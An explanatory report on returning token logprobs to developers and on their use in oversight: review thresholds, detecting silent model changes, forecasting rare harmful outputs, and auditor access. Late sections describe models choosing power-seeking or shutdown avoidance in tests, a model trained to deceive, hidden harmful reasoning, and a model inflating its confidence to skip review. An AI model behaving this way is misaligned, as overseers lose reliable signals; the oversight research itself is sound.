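The O'Reilly article makes the fullest argument for returning logprobs to developers. It says people blame models for unreliability that is partly the fault of the interfaces, which withhold tools that anyone running an open-weight model already has. If a model gives two competing tokens nearly equal probability, a developer who can see this could catch a shaky answer before it reaches a user. The article calls withholding logprobs a policy choice, arguing that the model computes the probabilities anyway and returning them would cost almost nothing.

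The article recommends that providers return at least the top 20 logprobs for the entire output, including the reasoning. Even 20 may be too few for a classification task with many labels. Most developers don't need this much detail, so the article suggests a separate interface for those who do. It notes that OpenAI and Google each already run more than one interface.

The article concedes that distillation is a real risk which companies have to consider carefully, since without logprobs copying a model takes longer and each example gives the copier less information. But it argues that secrecy also has a commercial cost, because developers who can't inspect a closed model's output may move to open models, which are cheaper and improving. As evidence, it cites the popularity of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that reached the top of US app stores. This is weak evidence about logprobs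 in particular, since most people who downloaded a chat app would never have seen a logprob.

The concession is probably too small. A footnote describes distillation from a partial list of probabilities as possible but "suboptimal", yet in the Samsung team's experiment the top 20 probabilities gave most of the benefit. The request also covers the reasoning, which is valuable to a competitor even without probabilities.

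OpenAI allows logprobs for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, and Google has stopped returning them for Gemini 3. The article is therefore also partly wrong or out of date when it states that OpenAI returns none for GPT-5 models and that Google returns the top 20. Google's withdrawal strengthens the writer's complaint about lost access.

The argument is strongest for models that answer without reasoning, especially in classification, where logprobs have predicted errors better than the model's stated confidence. For reasoning models, the writer is right that logprobs for the visible answer alone wouldn't be enough. But adding logprobs for the reasoning may not solve the problem, since the studies described earlier disagree about how useful they are.

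### What developers lost and what they use instead

The forum posts show some of the uses that were affected. The developer who started the GPT-5 thread had used logprobs to score answers based on retrieved documents, and had to remove the scores when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Another wanted to know how confident Gemini was in particular entries of a long structured record, which a single average over the whole output could not show. The developer who reported the Gemini 3 refusals was running a classifier. These developers may not be typical, but their projects resemble the uses Dong had recommended.

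OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.2 suggests replacing the unsupported settings with others that control how long the model reasons, how wordy the answer is and the maximum length of the output. None of these measures confidence, so developers have to choose among substitutes that each have drawbacks.

A developer can still get logprobs from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, but gives up the abilities of newer models. OpenAI is also retiring older models. Its reference page lists a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and most remaining versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but none for GPT-4.1 or the main versions of GPT-4o.

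**With reasoning switched off**, GPT-6 Luna can return logprobs, but it is somewhat less accurate on hard questions. To make up for the missing reasoning in GPT-5.2, OpenAI recommends telling the model to outline its steps before it answers. That may improve the answer, but it can make the final token's logprob less informative, as in the lamp price example.

**Repeated sampling** measures agreement between several answers. It works with any model and held up better than logprobs after reasoning, but its estimates are coarse. If a model has a 90% chance of choosing a label, that label will appear in seven or fewer of ten samples about 7% of the time. In the restaurant example, a developer would need about 280 samples on average to see "Negative" once, whereas one request for the top three logprobs gave its probability.

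Some interfaces also make sampling less convenient. OpenAI's Chat Completions can return up to 128 answers to one request, though developers pay for every token. Anthropic's compatibility layer and Google's Interactions API return only one answer per request, so developers have to send the request again for each additional sample.

Asking a model to state its confidence takes little effort, but the results vary so much between models and prompts that developers have to test them on their own task. *Using GPT-5.2* also includes sample instructions for the model to point out ambiguous questions and soften claims it can't support. These instructions might reduce overconfident wording, but they don't produce a score that software can compare with a threshold.

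A host such as DeepInfra returns logprobs for the open-weight models it runs. An open model is a full replacement only if it is good enough to do the job itself. If a developer uses it to score text written by GPT-6 or Claude, the logprobs measure how likely the open model would have been to generate that text. That model may assign a low probability to a correct answer because it hasn't learned the fact.

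Developers have to reset their thresholds whichever substitute they choose. A rule such as "send anything below 90% to a person" means something different when the 90% is a share of ten samples or a number the model wrote. The repeated changes at OpenAI and Google therefore create extra work for developers even when access later returns, and they are a good reason to build software that stops or calls for human review when the confidence score is missing.

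## What overseers can learn from token probabilities

Overseers check thousands of outputs at once, so a signal too weak to guide someone through a single answer can still be useful. They may also want to know what token probabilities measure directly, such as how likely a model is to write a particular reply, or whether its behavior has changed since last month. The evidence is strongest for those two uses. Token probabilities also help pick out wrong answers for review, but a threshold that works on familiar questions can fail badly on new ones.

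### Sending doubtful answers to a person

An organisation that sends answers below a confidence threshold to a person has to decide where to set the threshold. If the confidence score $p$ is calibrated, a review is worth its cost when

$$(1-p) \times \text{cost of an error} > \text{cost of a review}$$

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $40, the expected cost of skipping a review equals the cost of doing one at $p = 0.95$, where $p$ is the probability that the output is correct. The organisation should therefore review every output with a probability below 95%, assuming that reviewers never make mistakes.

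A second rule uses the margin between the top two choices. Suppose a model gives three labels 48%, 47% and 5% in one case and 48%, 27% and 25% in another. The top probability is the same, but the margin is 1 percentage point in the first case and 21 in the second. In the first case, a reviewer may be able to settle the label by comparing just the top two.

However, a margin rule adds nothing to a high threshold. If the top choice has at least 90%, the second has at most 10%, so the margin is at least 80 points. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), which classifies photographs of damaged industrial surfaces, combined a 90% threshold with a minimum margin of 10 points. The threshold caught both of the classifier's errors, but it sent 237 of the 270 images (88%) to a person. The margin rule added no further images.

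Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured this trade-off on a much larger set. This was a benchmark and not a live deployment. They gave 10,705 questions to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and nearly all the questions asked for a phrase from a supplied passage. The model got 81% right. The table converts their results for the average logprob of the answer's tokens into numbers per 1,000 answers:

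| Accuracy target for automated answers | Automated | Errors that get through | Sent to a person | Errors among those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 190 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 718 | 72 | 282 | 118 |
| 95% | 154 | 8 | 846 | 182 |
| 97% | 84 | 3 | 916 | 187 |

The first 282 reviews are worthwhile because about two in five of those answers are wrong. Raising the target from 90% to 95% takes another 564 reviews and catches only 64 more errors, or about one for every nine reviews.

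If reviewers miss 20% of the errors in the answers they check, 96 errors per 1,000 answers remain at the 90% target and 44 at the 95% target. But the stricter target triples the number of reviews. If the extra work made reviewers miss 45% of errors, 90 would remain, almost as many as at the looser target. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, therefore recommends capping the share of cases under review at what staff can handle and measuring how often reviewers accept a machine's error. It also recommends choosing the threshold on one set of cases, testing it on another, and not automating the task if no threshold meets the requirements.

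Testing on new cases is very important. Alves and Vermeersch also tried six sets of questions from other sources, on which the model was right 65% of the time. Using token logprobs, they could automate only 1.5% of these answers with the 90% target, down from 71.8%, and only 0.3% with the 95% target. Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose and tested each threshold on the same answers. The logprobs still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but too many wrong answers had very high scores. An organisation that kept its old threshold would have let through more errors without warning.

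A provider, or anyone running an open model, can do better with the model's internal activations. Alves and Vermeersch trained a simple probe on them, and it automated 62.1% of the original answers at the 95% target and 20.7% of the new ones. For closed models, they trained classifiers that read only the question, the supplied passage and the answer. The classifiers matched the logprobs' AUROC of 0.80 on the original questions, so an organisation with plenty of graded examples may not need logprobs. But on the new questions, the classifiers automated less than 1% of answers at the 95% target.

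The confidence the model stated in its answers did worst in this trial. It took only eight different values across all 10,705 answers, and no threshold reached even 90% accuracy. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found a milder version of this problem. Stated confidence ranked cases surprisingly well but was too coarse for setting thresholds, and calibrated token probabilities gave finer control.

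The ranking of these signals varies between studies. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared three signals for models that mark students' short answers, using seven models and three datasets, and found stated confidence the best calibrated. Some of those models were far larger than Gemma 2 2B, which may explain part of the difference. Even in that study, an organisation that accepted a 5% error rate could automate only 11% to 20% of the marking in the best cases. An organisation should compare the available signals on its own work and expect strict accuracy targets to leave most of that work with people.

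### Noticing that a model has changed

The model a provider serves may change after an auditor's one-time test, though people assume it stays the same. The provider may compress it to save money, change its hidden instructions or introduce a fault by accident. In 2025, for example, faults in Anthropic's systems degraded some of Claude's responses for weeks before anyone identified the cause. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

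*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to detect such changes from text alone. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the service under test. Software then counts the positions at which each pair of answers matches. If answers from the same source match each other more than answers from different sources do, the two models probably differ. To check whether the gap is due to chance, the software can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often a gap that large appears.

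With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as compression and watermarking, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (each is one model offered by one host) that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as if the host had used another company's model.

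Logprobs make small changes in a model much easier to detect. Suppose an update moves a token's probability from 30% to 31%. An auditor who counts how often the token appears would need about 17,000 samples from each version for the difference to reach two standard errors. The token's logprob moves from −1.204 to −1.171, which a handful of requests could reveal if the readings were steady enough. But readings fluctuate, partly because servers process different users' requests together, so a single mismatch doesn't prove that the model changed.

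Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, handle this by sending the letter "x" ten times, asking for one token in reply, and averaging the logprob of each token that appears in the top-k lists. They repeat this later and measure how much the averages have changed. They compared this method with Gao and colleagues' test and with a set of algebra questions, using 290 altered versions of five open models. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a changed model looks more different than an unchanged one.

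| Test | Requests per comparison | AUROC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra questions | 2,000 | 0.88 | $332 |
| Text comparison | 500 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Logprob tracking | 20 | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The text comparison did worse here than in its original evaluation because many of the changes were tiny. Some versions had only one step of further training. Logprob tracking and the algebra questions differ enormously in cost, but their difference in AUROC is within the margin of error.

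Because monitoring was cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could check 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Almost all involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay fixed, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody outside the hosts knows how many of the 37 were real. When the researchers asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

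A text-only method from some of the same researchers detects model changes nearly as well, which weakens this argument for returning logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how to search for prompts on which a model's top two tokens are almost exactly tied. With the temperature at zero, a model normally gives the same token every time, but on these prompts small numerical fluctuations make it alternate. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. Five such prompts with three samples each gave an AUROC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year.

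The text-only method also works on more services. Only 23% of the endpoints that answered the researchers' requests in 2025 returned logprobs, whereas the later study found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of 131 fairly cheap endpoints. A separate 23-day run on 53 endpoints found lasting changes on eight. In one case, a public changelog confirmed that the host had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with an entirely different one.

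Providers can obstruct either method. They could recognise the test prompts and answer with the old model's stored replies, although other prompts might then expose the inconsistency. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began to require at least 16 output tokens through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. Whatever the reason for the change, it made one-token tests more expensive there.

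An alarm also doesn't show what changed. The model signatures that Finlayson and colleagues proposed can help, but they require full token distributions. Some text-only tests are designed to ignore harmless adjustments. The one in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of substituted models and only 8% of small temperature changes, but it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model switched between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that nothing has changed, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers, warns that a pass covers only the prompts in the sample. An auditor could run a cheap test every hour and repeat the full safety evaluation whenever it raises an alarm.

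### Estimating rare behaviour

An auditor testing a model would need about 3 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a response with a probability of one in a million. But if users send a million similar requests a day, they will get one such response a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days.

An auditor who knows a reply's exact wording can calculate its probability from the logprobs of its tokens, without repeated sampling. For example, a reply of 20 tokens that each have a probability of 50% has a total logprob of $20 \times (-0.693) = -13.9$, which is a probability of about one in a million. The auditor needs an interface that can score text they supply. A list of the 20 most likely tokens at each position is a poor substitute, because an improbable reply may well include a token that isn't on the list.

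The auditor still can't score every question that users will ask. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, forecast the worst case from a small test. For each query, they measure the probability that the model produces a given harmful output. The highest of these probabilities tends to rise in a regular way as the number of queries $n$ grows:

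$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

Here $p_{\max}(n)$ is roughly the highest probability to expect among $n$ queries, and $C$ and $k$ are constants the researchers estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Under the formula, $-\ln p_{\max}$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the harmful output with a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 with a probability of one in 10,000. With ten times as many queries, $-\ln p_{\max}$ falls to two-thirds of its value, from 13.8 to 9.2. If that trend continues, it will be 6.1 for 10,000 queries, a probability of about 0.2%, and 4.1 for 100,000 queries, or about 1.7%. An auditor who never saw the harmful output in testing could therefore predict that the worst of 100,000 queries would produce it about once in 60 tries.

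Jones and colleagues tested this with automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all sizes of test and deployment, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they falsely reassure developers.

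Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, across 100,000 sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Token probabilities suit these questions well because the whole answer is a single token. As Jones and colleagues acknowledge, it's less clear that a model that picks an option on a test would act that way when given real tools.

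Most of the misuse forecasts used the probability of one fixed sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted how often sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku contained a key term. The same pattern mostly held and the forecasts were still accurate, but each of the 10,000 queries needed at least 100 replies, or at least a million in all. Using logprobs therefore considerably reduced the sampling required, but it also narrowed the definition of harm.

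Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, avoid having to choose one wording. They sample from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, have another model judge which replies are harmful, and then weight each harmful reply by

$$\frac{\text{its probability under the real model}}{\text{its probability under the altered copy}}$$

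If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely under the altered copy as under the original model, it gets a weight of one thousandth. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary counting. The method needs token probabilities to calculate the weights, and the auditor needs enough access to make the altered copy.

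The study shows why such estimates matter. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always picked the likeliest token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Minor rewording of a request could also change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one phrasing is a poor guide to the risk of another.

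Researchers are also working on text-only methods. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the chance of extreme resource use in ten open-weight models and two leading commercial ones. Its estimates varied a lot with the kinds of prompt it assumed, a problem that logprobs don't solve. Jones and colleagues assumed that users would ask the same kinds of question as the test, and didn't study attackers who adapt to the model.

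### Access for outside auditors

Companies have usually let outside auditors do little more than send prompts and read the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why this is too little. There are too many possible inputs to test, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter and may miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. The auditor can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a safe answer may come from a filter that an attacker can bypass. A company that knows the test questions can fix the answers to those questions and leave the underlying fault in place. And the model's explanation of a decision may not match how it reached that decision.

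Token probabilities let an auditor see whether a small change to a prompt makes a harmful reply more likely, even when the model still refuses. This helps the auditor search for prompts that break the model's safeguards. But the probabilities don't show which behavior comes from the model and which from its filters, or why the model makes its decisions. Casper and colleagues regard many attacks that use probabilities as inefficient versions of what an auditor could do with full access. They mainly argue for access to weights and activations, the ability to train the model further, and documents about how the company built and tested it. A company that gave auditors only token probabilities would meet a small part of that request.

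*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on outputs. It argues that access to them is the minimum for an informative audit, because they are direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice, and that this access carries less risk than stronger forms of access. This is compatible with the other paper, which explains why an audit should go beyond outputs.

To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest three safeguards for auditors' access. A company could build an interface that lets auditors run their own analyses on the model but not copy its weights. In one version, the auditors develop their tests on a mock model, and the company then runs them on the real one. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Finally, contracts and regulation could require confidentiality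 and bar conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

Logprobs would be among the easier things to provide through such an interface. Releasing only a reply's total logprob, the safer option described earlier, would be enough for the fixed-wording estimates by Jones and colleagues. Tracking changes requires only a short top-k list.

### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act deal with understanding and overseeing high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. A general chat assistant isn't high-risk merely because many people use it.

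Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 13(3)(d) also requires the instructions to describe the human oversight measures, including any technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. Article 14, as originally adopted, requires that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on that output, and override or stop the system.

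Neither article mentions token probabilities or requires any particular confidence score. A provider could comply by publishing error rates for different kinds of case, by flagging inputs unlike those it had tested, or in other ways. If it built a confidence display as an oversight measure, Article 13 would require it to describe the display in the instructions. A display that made people agree more often with wrong answers, as shaded words may have done in the medical experiment, would be hard to reconcile with Article 14's provision on over-reliance. The two articles protect deployers and the people who oversee the systems, but they don't give outside researchers a right to logprobs.

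The requirements aren't in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them when it amended the Act in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

### Where the signal fails

A threshold can't catch an error that the model makes with high confidence, so Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also review some of the high-confidence answers. In their trial, the 95% target would automate 1,540 of every 10,000 answers. Checking a tenth of these at random would find about eight errors if the target still held, and about 15 if the error rate had doubled. The organisation would need several such batches to be sure that the error rate had risen, but without these checks it would have no warning.

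An independent checker can also catch errors that the model's own confidence doesn't reveal. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared two ways to flag faulty steps in mathematical solutions by Mistral-7B, a small open model: the lowest token logprob in each step, and the score from a separate model trained to judge reasoning. The logprobs didn't require a second model, but they were clearly worse at detecting faults. An overseer might still use them where a separate checker would be too expensive.

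Overseers can also easily misread low probability as a sign of guessing or deception. The auditing tool by Lucas and colleagues colours tokens in five bands, and its designers expect auditors to see at once when a model is "guessing", but the model may only be choosing between phrasings. The colours are even less informative about intent. A model that had learned in training to deceive users about a product's safety could give the false claim a probability of 99%, while an honest model might give 30% to an unusual but accurate word. Auditors can use logprobs to estimate how often a model will write deceptive text, but they need other evidence to establish that the text is deceptive and why the model produces it.

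Hidden reasoning interferes with several of these uses. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues couldn't run their test on two endpoints because the host hid the reasoning, including the first token of output. Rare behaviour is a more fundamental problem. Suppose a model reaches a harmful plan in one of every 10,000 passages of reasoning and then almost always acts on it. An auditor who measured the probability of the harmful action after each of 100 randomly sampled passages would have a 1% chance of including one with the plan. The other 99% of the time, the action would look far rarer than it is. To find such a passage, the auditor would have to sample the reasoning many more times, or use a method like Angell and colleagues' on the reasoning as well as the answer.

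Finally, token probabilities can stop being informative once a developer trains a model on them. Suppose a developer rewards answers that pass a 90% threshold, hoping to reduce the number of reviews. The model could learn to be right more often, or it could just make its probabilities more extreme. If it tripled the gap between the logits of two options, a 70% answer would become a 93% answer and skip review, although it was no more likely to be right. If every answer changed this way, the organisation could restore the old workload by raising the threshold. But training might raise the probabilities of some wrong answers more than those of right ones, and changing the threshold could not correct for that.

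GPT-4 became less calibrated after post-training, which shows that ordinary training can distort token probabilities even when they aren't the target. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, reward only one for high confidence, and compare how well their logprobs predicted errors on new questions. Until someone shows that logprobs still predict errors after such training, overseers who depend on them should ask providers whether logprobs have been a training target, and should recheck their thresholds after every update.
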